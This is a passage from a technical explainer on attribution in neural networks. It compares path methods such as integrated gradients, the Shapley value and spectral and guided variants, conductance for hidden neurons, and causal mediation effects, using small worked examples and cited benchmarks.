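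*Symmetric monotonicity* requires that if the slope in one input is never greater than the slope in another, the first input gets no more credit per unit of movement than the second. Together with completeness, dummy and linearity, this condition also leaves only the straight-line path, at least for smooth functions. In ReLU(a + b − 2) the two slopes are equal everywhere, so a and b must get the same credit per unit, which again gives them 1/3 and 2/3. H. Peyton Young used this condition in 1985 to characterise the Aumann-Shapley method. It makes sense for prices, since two buyers of the same good expect to pay the same for each unit, but anyone who prefers the equal split will reject assigning credit by the unit.

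The last of these theorems starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both inputs going from 0 to 2, the Shapley value gives each input half of the total of 2¹⁰¹. The straight line gives 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and the straight line's split equitable, because x₁ appears in the product 100 times. If we require every product of powers to be divided in proportion to its exponents, and add a continuity condition, only the straight line remains. But requiring this comes close to assuming the answer. The division also depends on the scale of each input, as with a²b.

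| Function and change in (a, b) | Straight line | Shapley value | Serial cost sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab, (0, 0) to (1, 2) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 3/2 |
| ReLU(a + b − 2), (0, 0) to (1, 2) | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| a²b, (0, 0) to (1, 1) | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, and they treat the added axioms as describing the contexts where the straight line is preferable. Ward and colleagues go further and call the uniqueness claims irrelevant to most machine-learning applications.

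### Staying close to the data

Ward and colleagues also prefer the straight line, but because edge paths often go through inputs unlike the network's training data, where its behaviour can be close to arbitrary.

Ward and colleagues tested this on a toy problem with two features and two classes. The training data were 300 points around (0, 0) and 300 around (1, 1), in clouds stretched along the diagonal, so the two features were usually both high or both low. The model was an ensemble of randomised decision trees. They explained its scores for 20 points on the diagonal, using all 600 training points as baselines and averaging the results. The Shapley value and the straight-line path both gave the two features about equal credit.

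Then they added points scattered uniformly over a wider region, retrained the model and repeated the calculation with the same 600 baselines. With 25 extra points, the Shapley value began to favour feature 1. With 100, the ratio of feature 1's Shapley credit to feature 2's exceeded 2 for some of the points, and with 200 it was as high as 6. The straight-line credits stayed fairly stable.

The edge paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1) go through (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the original data had almost no points, so each background point added there could change the model's output a lot. The straight line runs through the two clouds of data, where a few extra points made little difference.

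The later Shapley values were closer to those of a perfect model, though, because the model had learned more about the corners. Ward and colleagues defined the class probabilities by a formula, so we can see what a perfect model would do. The formula makes class 2 practically certain at (1, 0) and practically impossible at (0, 1). Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), feature 1 therefore gets all the credit whichever feature is changed first, and its Shapley value is the whole change. On the straight line between the same points, each feature gets very nearly half, so the two methods would still disagree about a perfect model.

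The choice between the Shapley value and the straight line depends on whether we care what the model does in the corners, where one feature is high and the other is low. If such inputs can occur, the Shapley value contains useful information that the straight line misses. If they never occur, it's strange for an explanation to depend on them. Ward and colleagues similarly recommend the Shapley value where switching one feature at a time is meaningful, as with players on a team, who can't be partly present. They recommend the straight line where a gradual change is meaningful. They also recommend it where the right choice is unclear, because it usually stays closer to the data.

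They also suggest choosing the most probable path, given how likely each state is to change into each other state. This would give the path a meaning of its own, but we would need to know those probabilities.

### Paths that depend on the network

Credit maps for images often look speckled, with high credit on scattered pixels that have nothing obvious to do with the object. A common explanation is that gradients fluctuate sharply along the straight line and the fluctuations don't fully cancel. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduced a path that tries to avoid them:

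1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient of the output there.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, choose those with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
3. Move only these pixels some way towards their final values, and credit each with its gradient times its movement.
4. Compute the gradient at the new point and repeat until every pixel matches the input.

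Each pixel moves only towards its final value, so the method satisfies completeness, dummy and non-decreasing positivity. With N pixels, the path can be up to √N times as long as the straight line. The method is also slow to compute because each step depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel.

However, the path depends on f, and Friedman's theorem covers only paths that don't, so linearity can fail. Suppose a and b go from 0 to 1, and we use a simple version of the rule that always moves the input with the smaller slope. For f = ab + a, the slope in a starts at 1 and the slope in b at 0, so b moves first and gets no credit. Then a moves with a slope of 2 and gets 2. The function 2b on its own gives 2 to b, so if linearity held, a and b would each get 2 for the sum ab + a + 2b. But the slope in b now starts at 2, so a moves first and gets 1, and b then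 gets 3. Adding 2b has moved the credit for the product ab from a to b, even though 2b doesn't depend on a.

This matters if we want to explain an average of several networks by averaging their explanations. It also makes the credits harder to interpret, because a change in one part of the function can change how the method divides credit for another part.

### Paths that depend on the image

A path can adapt to the image without depending on the network. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) subtract the baseline from the image, which leaves a grid of numbers for each colour channel. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to write each grid as a sum of simple patterns ranked by strength, where each pattern is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In photographs, the strong patterns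 tend to contain broad shapes and the weak ones fine texture and noise.

The path brings in the strong patterns first. With the paper's settings, the strongest pattern enters over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong enters between 30% and 70%, and the faintest patterns enter over the last 40%. If every pattern entered over the whole path, the path would be the straight line.

Because the path depends only on the baseline and the image, the method keeps linearity, completeness and dummy. But it can violate symmetry. One example is a two-by-two image with a black baseline, where every pixel is white (1) except the bottom right one, which is black (0). If the patterns enter strictly one after the other, the first takes the top left pixel to 1.17, the top right pixel to 0.72 and the black pixel to 0.45. The second then brings them all to their correct values. For a network that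 multiplies the two top pixels, the credits are about 0.28 for the left one and 0.72 for the right one, although the two are interchangeable and equally bright. Kim and colleagues prove a narrower symmetry. If quarter turns and reflections of the whole image don't change a network's output, then turning or reflecting the image turns or reflects the credits in the same way.

In the example, pixels also overshoot and turn back, so non-decreasing positivity isn't guaranteed either. Even the black pixel, which has the same value in the image and the baseline, changes along the path and could get credit in another network.

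### Changing the weights instead of the path

We can also keep the straight line and weight some parts more than others. Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025), in *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, multiply the gradient at each point t by a weight g(t). To explain a classifier of brain scans, they used g(t) = eᵗ, which emphasises points near the actual scan. The method keeps linearity, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but in general it satisfies completeness only if the weight is 1 everywhere.

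Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the two-route network, y has a slope of 1 in each input only in the second half. With the weight eᵗ, the direct input and m each get ∫ eᵗ dt from 1/2 to 1, which is about 1.07. The total is 2.14, but y changes by only 1. Dividing the weights by their average still gives a total of 1.24, because y rises only on the half of the path where the weights are larger.

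In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) pick baselines at random along the straight line and average the integrated-gradients credits. This is the same as using a weight that rises from 0 to 1 along the path. They worked out that the credits sum to the output at the actual input minus the average output at the sampled baselines. If the baselines are uniform along the line, the weight is g(t) = t. The direct input and m then get 3/8 each, and the missing 1/4 is the average of y along the line.

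The paper also proves that uniform sampling cuts the variance of the credits to a third when the gradients contain independent random noise. But the weights also shrink the credits. For a linear function, every credit falls by half while the standard deviation falls only to about 58% of its former size, so the noise increases by about 15% relative to the credits.

There is a simple way to change the weights and keep completeness. Divide the path into short steps, and let Δfₖ be the change in output over step k. Give input i a fraction wᵢₖ of this change, where the fractions at each step sum to 1:

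creditᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ Δfₖ

The change in output at each step is divided among the inputs, so the credits sum to the total change whatever fractions we choose. Integrated gradients fits this form when the output changes at every step. Each input's fraction is then the output's slope with respect to that input times the input's movement, divided by the sum of these products over all inputs.

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, make each fraction proportional to exp(slope²/τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the credit on the inputs with the steepest slopes, and a very high one spreads it almost evenly across all inputs. The researchers found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks.

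Achieving completeness this way violates the dummy axiom, because an input with a slope of 0 still has a weight of exp(0) = 1. For example, let f = a, and let a and an irrelevant second input b both go from 0 to 1. With τ = 3, a gets about 0.58 and b about 0.42. An earlier method in the same comparison uses fractions proportional to the squared slope itself, so it would give b nothing.

### What the benchmarks measure

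Most of these papers rank the pixels by credit, then remove or add them in that order. In a *deletion* test, we remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and the network's confidence should drop quickly if the ranking is good. In an *insertion* test, we start without the pixels and add the highest-ranked ones first, and a good ranking should make confidence rise quickly.

Kim and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with the ResNet18 network, the spectral path scored 0.34, the guided path 0.25 and the straight line 0.16. The spectral path scored best in seven of the nine combinations of three datasets and three networks. Two methods that use a generative model to keep the path among realistic images scored within 0.01 of the straight line on ImageNet, which is some evidence that staying close to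 the data does not improve these scores. In a small trial on text, the spectral method approached the straight line's results only with settings that made the two paths similar.

Myana and colleagues report that the entropy-regularised method had almost no advantage on ranking tests, where it led the strongest competing method by 0.44% on average over six ImageNet networks. It led by about 28% on agreement with the object's outline, and its credits were about 55 times as stable under small changes to the image.

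The rankings also vary between papers. Kim and colleagues found that the guided path beat the straight line at deletion on all three of their ImageNet networks, but Myana and colleagues found that it lost on all six of theirs. Both groups used ImageNet, black baselines and 200 steps, but with different networks and somewhat different procedures.

It is easy to make a credit map stable without making it faithful. If we divide the change in output equally among all pixels, the map has no speckle and hardly changes when the image does, but it contains no information about which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee a faithful explanation. Similarly, Kim and colleagues' path is optimal in the sense that it captures as much of the image as possible with few patterns, but they don't claim that this makes the credits faithful.

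Agreement with the object's outline is a good sign only if the network uses the object, and the network that Zhang and colleagues trained on synthetic images had learned to ignore the objects at the centre. Kim and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels and trained a new network on what remained. The spectral method did best, with the new network's accuracy falling to about 30% when half the pixels were removed. This is evidence that the method finds pixels with useful information about the class, but the original network may not use that information in the same way.

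Deletion and insertion test the original network, and a method that does well on them is useful for finding pixels that matter. But they can't determine how to divide an interaction. Suppose one method attributes 0.9 to the direct input of the two-route network and 0.1 to m, and another does the reverse. The direct input and m are interchangeable in the formula for y, so the two methods score the same on each test.

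## Passing credit to hidden neurons

We can move the inputs from their baseline to their actual values along any path. That choice also determines the path of every hidden activation, because the network computes the activations from the inputs. Integrated gradients along the input path therefore already imply a credit for every hidden neuron.

### Splitting integrated gradients with the chain rule

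Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, called this implied credit *conductance*. Take a network whose output f depends on the inputs only through one hidden layer, with activations h₁, …, hₖ. If input i moves by Δxᵢ along the straight line, its integrated-gradients credit is

creditᵢ = Δxᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dt

By the chain rule, the slope inside the integral is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron:

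∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ ∂f/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

So the credit of input i splits into pieces, one for each neuron j that it passes through:

cᵢⱼ = Δxᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dt

We can arrange the pieces in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Each row adds up to its input's integrated-gradients credit, and each column adds up to its neuron's conductance. The whole table adds up to the change in output, so conductance satisfies completeness.

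The table can also be used to rank neurons for one part of an input. Lundstrom and colleagues took a photograph of two traffic lights and added up only the rows for the pixels around the right-hand light. When they switched off the top 1% of neurons in one layer by this ranking, the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the input credits moved from the right light to the left one. When they instead switched off the top 1% by ordinary conductance, confidence fell to 0.939 and the credits scattered over the image.

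### The curve that the activations trace

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that conductance is itself a path method, with the hidden activations as its coordinates. The proof starts from a column of the table and moves the sum over inputs inside the integral:

conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hⱼ · (Σᵢ ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ · Δxᵢ) dt

On the straight line, input i moves at the constant speed Δxᵢ. The bracket therefore adds up, over all inputs, how fast the input moves times how strongly hⱼ responds to it. By the chain rule again, this is the speed at which hⱼ itself moves:

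conductanceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hⱼ · hⱼ′(t) dt

This is the path formula from before, with hidden neurons in place of inputs. The integration path is the curve that the activations trace while the inputs move in a straight line. The curve usually bends because the neurons switch on at different times. The same proof works for any other input path if we replace Δxᵢ with the speed of input i along that path.

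Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje call this form *neuron integrated gradients*. It takes much less computation than the original formula, which needs the slope of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation scaled badly. The new formula needs only the activations and one gradient computation at each step. We multiply each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation since the previous step, and add up the products. The method is still in use. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) applies it to search-ranking models.

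### Counting the skip connection

The derivation assumed that the output depends on the inputs only through the hidden layer. The two-route network breaks this assumption, because x also reaches y over a skip connection. The chain rule then has an extra term:

dy/dx = ∂y/∂x + ∂y/∂m · dm/dx

The conductance of m comes only from the second term. To restore completeness, we treat the skip connection as another neuron in the hidden layer, which copies x and receives the credit for the direct route.

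In general, the coordinates have to form a *cut*, a set that every route from input to output crosses exactly once. If a route misses the coordinates, its credit is left out of the total, and if it crosses them twice, its credit is counted twice. According to Captum's *Layer Attribution*, a manual page for an attribution software library, users therefore can't combine layers when one feeds into another.

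In transformers, skip connections bypass every layer, so the neurons of a single layer are never a cut, and their conductances needn't add up to the change in output. The *residual stream*, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, is a cut if we take it between two layers and at every word position.

### One third or one half

Let x rise steadily from 0 to 1 in the two-route network. The activations trace the curve described earlier, flat until x = 1/2 and then twice as steep as x. It crosses the line x + m = 1 at (2/3, 1/3), and y starts to rise there. By the crossing-point rule, each coordinate gets its remaining increase:

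credit of direct input = 1 − 2/3 = 1/3

credit of m = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

The slopes give the same answer. While y is rising, its slope is 3, of which 1 comes over the direct connection and 2 through m. The total of 1 therefore splits in the ratio 1 to 2. (Adding up direct and indirect effects over many tiny steps of x also gives this split.)

A computer estimates these numbers with a finite number of steps. With 10 equal steps and the gradient taken at the end of each step, the estimates are 0.4 and 0.8. With 100 steps they are 0.34 and 0.68. The amount by which their sum exceeds 1 is a check on whether the steps are small enough.

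We could also ignore how m was computed and draw a new straight line from the baseline activations (0, 0) to the actual ones (1, 1). As before, that line gives the direct input and m a credit of 1/2 each.

The split along the traced curve measures how much of the rise in y came through m as x rose. Every point on the curve is a state that the network reaches for some value of x. With only one input, any steady movement from 0 to 1 traces the same curve, so the split doesn't depend on choosing a straight-line path for the input, as it does with several inputs.

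With the fresh line, we divide the change in the output neuron between its two inputs as each goes from 0 to 1. The division doesn't depend on the earlier layers, which is sensible if we want to study the neuron as a component that could sit in another network. But the line goes through states that the network can't reach without intervention. The point (1/2, 1/2) is one such state, because the network has m at 0 when the direct input is 1/2.

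The two methods are easy to confuse. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists the traced curve as "Layer Conductance" and the fresh line as "Layer Integrated Gradients". Its "Neuron Integrated Gradients" is a third method, which divides a neuron's activation among the inputs. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes conductance as an integral along a straight line between activations, but that is the fresh line.

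### Credits that fit from layer to layer

Sometimes one layer's credits constrain another's. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks' outputs rise from 0 to 1 as the input moves from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Integrated gradients give x₁ a credit of 1.5 and x₂ a credit of −0.5 in both networks.

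The hidden neurons of g are p = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and q = ReLU(x₂). x₁ affects the output only through p, and nothing else affects p, so p and x₁ should have the same credit. They do on the traced curve. The output starts to rise halfway along, when p overtakes q and both are 1/2. From there to the end of the curve, p rises by 1.5 to 2, and q rises by 0.5 to 1. Since q enters with a minus sign, the credits are 1.5 for p and −0.5 for q.

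On a new line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), p is always twice q, so the output rises from the start. The credits are 2 for p and −1 for q. They add up to 1, as they should, but p now has half a unit more credit than its only source.

The traced curve always avoids this problem, because the credits of inputs and neurons are row and column sums of the same table. The same holds between two hidden layers, because the same movement of the inputs drives both. Fresh lines at different layers correspond to different movements, and in general no single table contains both sets of credits. Extending the traced curve's table to chains of several neurons takes more applications of the chain rule.

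The traced curve also avoids a weakness of the straight line, whose credits change when we rescale a coordinate nonlinearly. If the two-route network stored m² instead of m and took the square root before the output neuron, a straight line in the new coordinates would give about 0.62 to the direct input and 0.38 to the stored number. The traced curve would still give 1/3 and 2/3, because the curve changes along with the scale.

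But conductance can also give strange results. Consider two hidden neurons, u = ReLU(2x − 1) and v = ReLU(2x − 2u), and an output y = ReLU(v + 2u − 1). As x goes from 0 to 1, v rises from 0 to 1 at the halfway point, then falls back to 0. The output stays at 0 for the first half and rises to 1 in the second, while v is falling. So v gets a credit of −1, and the direct connection from u to y gets 2.

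v is off at both the actual input and the baseline, so setting it to its baseline value changes nothing, and a fresh line gives it no credit. The −1 correctly describes what happened along the way, since y would have risen faster if v hadn't been falling, but it is misleading about which neurons matter at the actual input.

### The same function without a mediator

We can replace the whole two-route network with one neuron:

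y = ReLU(3x − 2)

The network without m gives the same output as the original for every x. At x = 1, the input's credit is still 1, as implementation invariance requires, but none of it goes through m, whereas 2/3 did in the original.

Other networks fall between these two. For example, let m = ReLU(x − 1/2) and y = ReLU(2x + m − 3/2). The output again matches that of the other two networks for every x, but the final slope of 3 is now the sum of 2 from the direct connection and 1 through m. The traced curve gives 2/3 of the credit to the direct route and 1/3 to m. The mediated credit is therefore 0, 1/3 or 2/3, depending on which of the three networks we use.

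This difference would be a fault in the credits of inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can end at either of two equivalent networks for accidental reasons, and that the credits of inputs shouldn't depend on which. With a hidden neuron, though, we are asking about the network's internal design. A method that always gave the same mediated credit would be wrong about at least two of the three networks.

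Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje nonetheless list implementation invariance among the benefits of neuron integrated gradients. This is right in a limited sense. For a fixed layer, a neuron's conductance depends only on the function from the inputs to the layer's activations and the function from those activations to the output. We can implement either function differently without changing the credits.

The dependence becomes a problem when people read neuron credits as facts about the task. A credit of 2/3 for m doesn't mean that computing this function requires a mediator. Neuron rankings are similarly fragile. If we split m into two identical copies, each with half the output weight, each copy gets 1/3 and ties with the direct input for the highest credit.

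The credits also depend on the choice of coordinates. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat neurons as the units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) makes this point about the activations inside a transformer's layers. But the residual stream has no such built-in units, and we could describe it with rotated axes, which would change the individual credits but not their sum.

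### Other scores for hidden neurons

Several simpler scores were in use before conductance, and some are still common. *Internal influence*, which Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, averages the output's slope in a neuron along the path:

influenceⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hⱼ dt

Internal influence leaves out how the neuron's value changes, so it can have the wrong sign, as Dhamdhere and colleagues show with a small example. Let a hidden neuron compute h = −x and let the output be h. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The neuron is the only one in its layer, so it should get the full change of −1, and its conductance is −1. Its internal influence is +1 because the output rises when h rises. That sign is right for a measure of sensitivity but wrong for a share of the output's change.

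A common fix is to multiply the average slope by the neuron's total change. This still gives the wrong credit if the neuron changes at an uneven rate along the path. In the two-route network, the slope in m is 1 for the last third of the path and 0 before that, so m gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. The direct input also gets 1/3, so the total is only 2/3. Arora, Wu and colleagues call conductance "arguably the most principled" extension to hidden neurons and regret that recent benchmarks use variants like this fix. However, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka attribution* that the fix agreed closely with conductance on one language-model benchmark.

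*Gradient times activation* multiplies a neuron's activation by the output's slope with respect to that neuron at the actual input. It ignores everything between the baseline and the input, so it fails when the output saturates. If h = 2x and the output is min(h, 1), the slope at x = 1 is 0 and h gets no credit, although it is responsible for the whole output. A threshold can instead make the score too large. If the output is ReLU(h − 1) and h = 1.01, the output is 0.01 but h gets a score of 1.01. The method is popular because it takes a single gradient computation. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a version of it to select neurons, and finds that scores based only on the activation do less than half as well as the gradient alone.

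*DeepLIFT*, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje introduced in 2017, replaces slopes with ratios of changes. Its *Rescale rule* replaces the slope of a ReLU with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that DeepLIFT then chains these ratios through the network the same way the chain rule does with gradients.

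The ratio for a ReLU is its average slope between the two endpoints, so the rule amounts to using a separate straight-line path at each neuron. In the two-route network, the sum inside the output neuron goes from −1 to 1 while y goes from 0 to 1. The ratio is therefore 1/2, and the direct input and m each get 1/2 of credit.

| Score in the two-route network | Direct input | m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
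| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fresh straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |

DeepLIFT's credits also fit together from layer to layer, because it passes them back through the network one layer at a time. But this can make the inputs' credits depend on how the network computes its function. In network g, DeepLIFT gives 2 to p and −1 to q, and passes the same amounts back to x₁ and x₂. In network f, which computes the same function, it gives x₁ and x₂ credits of 1.5 and −0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues say this happens because the chain rule doesn't hold in general for ratios of changes. It holds along a single chain, where the intermediate changes cancel, but it can fail when one neuron combines several numbers.

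### The experiments of 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 *filters*, groups of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten highest-scoring filters and switched them off one at a time. They then compared each filter's score with the drop in the network's score for its top label. They did the same with the 256 filters of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The average correlations were:

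| Score | Image model | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The negative correlation shows that the sign error of internal influence also occurs in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues say this happens because internal influence leaves out a factor that was mostly negative in the sentiment model.

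Gradient times activation ranked first in both models, but Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the test artificially favours it. Switching off one filter at a time is close to measuring a gradient. The two-route network is an extreme case, because removal and gradient times activation both give each part a credit of 1. No complete method can assign the same credits as removal when parts interact like this.

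Conductance came out ahead in two of their other tests. In the first, they switched off the image model's filters in order of conductance. The prediction changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. When they switched off the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the prediction changed for only 5 images. In the second test, they trained small classifiers on the filters that scored highest for a class under each method. With five filters, accuracy averaged 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation and 49% for internal influence. With 20 filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only about 3 percentage points.

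Lundstrom and colleagues later ranked neurons by their average conductance over a training set. In a convolutional layer, removing the top neurons first quickly destroyed the network's accuracy, while removing the bottom ones first mostly reduced accuracy less than removing neurons at random. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference, perhaps because importance was spread evenly across the layer's neurons.

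Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared neuron integrated gradients with DeepLIFT on a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits. They reset a tenth of a layer's neurons to their baseline activations together and measured how far the change in output was from the sum of those neurons' credits.

| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
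| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, default settings | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |

DeepLIFT did best with its default settings, which add a second rule, *RevealCancel*, in the fully connected layers. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje still hesitate to recommend it over neuron integrated gradients in every case, because DeepLIFT's credits depend on how the network is implemented. They also note that better batching would have made their own method faster.

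The other errors in each layer are within 1% of one another. Even a single gradient at the actual input did as well as 100 steps along the traced curve, so the test did not distinguish between paths on this network.

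## Direct, indirect and interaction effects through one neuron

Epidemiologists divided effects into direct and mediated parts long before anyone computed conductance. Suppose people who stop smoking have fewer heart attacks. Some of the benefit may come through lower blood pressure and some by other routes, and a doctor may want to know how much comes through blood pressure. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the usual way of posing this question to a 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, extended the idea to any system of equations in which some variables determine others, which includes neural networks.

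The definitions compare outputs at a few settings of the direct input and the mediator, without using gradients or curves. Each standard way of dividing an effect still corresponds to an integration path.

### Four outputs and six effects

Let y(d, m) be the output when the direct connection carries d and the mediator has activation m. When the input changes from x₀ to x₁, the mediator changes from m₀ to m₁. Setting the direct input and the mediator separately gives four outputs: y(x₀, m₀), y(x₁, m₀), y(x₀, m₁) and y(x₁, m₁). In the two-route network, the first three are 0 and the last is 1.

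| Effect | Definition | Two-route network |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | y(x₁, m₁) − y(x₀, m₀) | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | y(x₁, m₀) − y(x₀, m₀) | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | y(x₀, m₁) − y(x₀, m₀) | 0 |
| Total direct effect | y(x₁, m₁) − y(x₀, m₁) | 1 |
| Total indirect effect | y(x₁, m₁) − y(x₁, m₀) | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect at m | y(x₁, m) − y(x₀, m) | m, for m from 0 to 1 |

A *pure* effect is the change in output from switching one route while the other is at its baseline value. A *total* direct or indirect effect is the change from switching one route while the other is at its actual value. (The plain "total effect" is the whole change in output.) Adding one part at a time to the baseline measures the pure effects, which sum to 0 in this network. Removing one part at a time measures the total direct and indirect effects, which sum to 2.

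The controlled direct effect depends on where we hold the mediator. In the two-route network it is 0 if we hold m at 0, 1/2 if we hold m at 1/2, and 1 if we hold m at 1. Pearl points out that there is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant can't block a direct connection. To isolate the mediated route, we have to patch the direct connection alone, as before.

Pearl illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The pure direct effect of the treatment is zero, because the patient would have taken no aspirin without it. The controlled direct effect is not zero if we fix the aspirin at a suitable dose. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie that matches the two-route network even more closely. A drug activates proteins in the body,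 then works with them to attack a disease. Neither works without the other, so both pure effects are zero even though the patient gets better.

These zeros are correct answers to practical questions. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the manufacturer wants to eliminate the headaches. The pure direct effect measures whether the drug would still work without the aspirin. Pearl's other example is hiring. If employers can't find out an applicant's gender, gender can affect their decisions only through qualifications, and the pure indirect effect is the difference that would remain.

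These effects are hard to measure in patients because we would have to test the same people both with and without treatment, an observation Pearl credits to Robins and Greenland. Much of the research on mediation is therefore about the assumptions needed to estimate average effects from data. With a network, we can run the same input as often as we like and combine activations from different runs. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) stresses that researchers can measure and change a network's variables with perfect precision. This removes the estimation problem, but we still have to decide which effect we want to measure.

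### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

Pearl called these effects *natural* when the mediator takes the value it would naturally have under one input or the other. In Pearl's paper, the natural direct and indirect effects are the pure direct and pure indirect effects, respectively. Many later authors use "natural indirect effect" to mean the total indirect effect.

*On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) notes that Pearl renamed the pure effects "natural", but it uses "natural indirect effect" to mean the total indirect effect. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) also uses the term this way. In *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect*, Gao, Li and Luo (2020) give both ways of splitting the total effect and label the two parts "natural direct" and "natural indirect"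 each time. Their later paper, *Decomposition of the Total Effect for Two Mediators* (2020), uses "natural indirect" only for the total indirect effect.

A natural indirect effect through m in the two-route network could therefore be 0 or 1, depending on the author's definition. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids this ambiguity by using the full names "pure natural indirect effect" and "total natural indirect effect". *Causal mediation analysis* (2021) avoids it by adding a subscript, so that NIE₁ is the indirect effect with the direct input at its actual value.

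The choice of definition also determines whether the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) add connections between a network's inputs so that one input can affect the output through another. They define both the direct and the indirect effect as pure effects, but describe the total effect as their sum. This is true of linear networks, but in the two-route network the two pure effects sum to 0 while the output rises by 1.

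Pearl's formula for the total effect accounts for this by subtracting the indirect effect of the reverse change, from x₁ back to x₀, from the direct effect of the forward change. In the two-route network, the forward direct effect is 0. The reverse indirect effect is −1, because y falls by 1 when m falls from 1 to 0 and the direct input stays at 1. The total effect is therefore 0 − (−1) = 1.

### Each decomposition is a path

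We can split the total effect into two parts that always add up by passing through one of the two middle outputs. Passing through y(x₁, m₀) gives

total effect = pure direct effect + total indirect effect

and passing through y(x₀, m₁) gives

total effect = pure indirect effect + total direct effect

These are the two edge paths described earlier. The first moves the direct input and then m, and the second moves them in the reverse order.

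For either route, the total version of the effect minus the pure version is the *interaction*:

interaction = y(x₁, m₁) − y(x₁, m₀) − y(x₀, m₁) + y(x₀, m₀)

In the two-route network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Each decomposition assigns the whole interaction to the route that switches last. By the area formula, the interaction is also the integral of the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the two edge paths, so it is the amount of credit that moves between the routes when we change paths.

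*Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* describes the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect as the most commonly defined pair. Under this convention, we give the interaction to the mediator and would report that 100% of the effect in the two-route network passes through m. But the interaction occurs only when both m and the direct input change, so its dependence on m doesn't justify giving all of it to the mediator.

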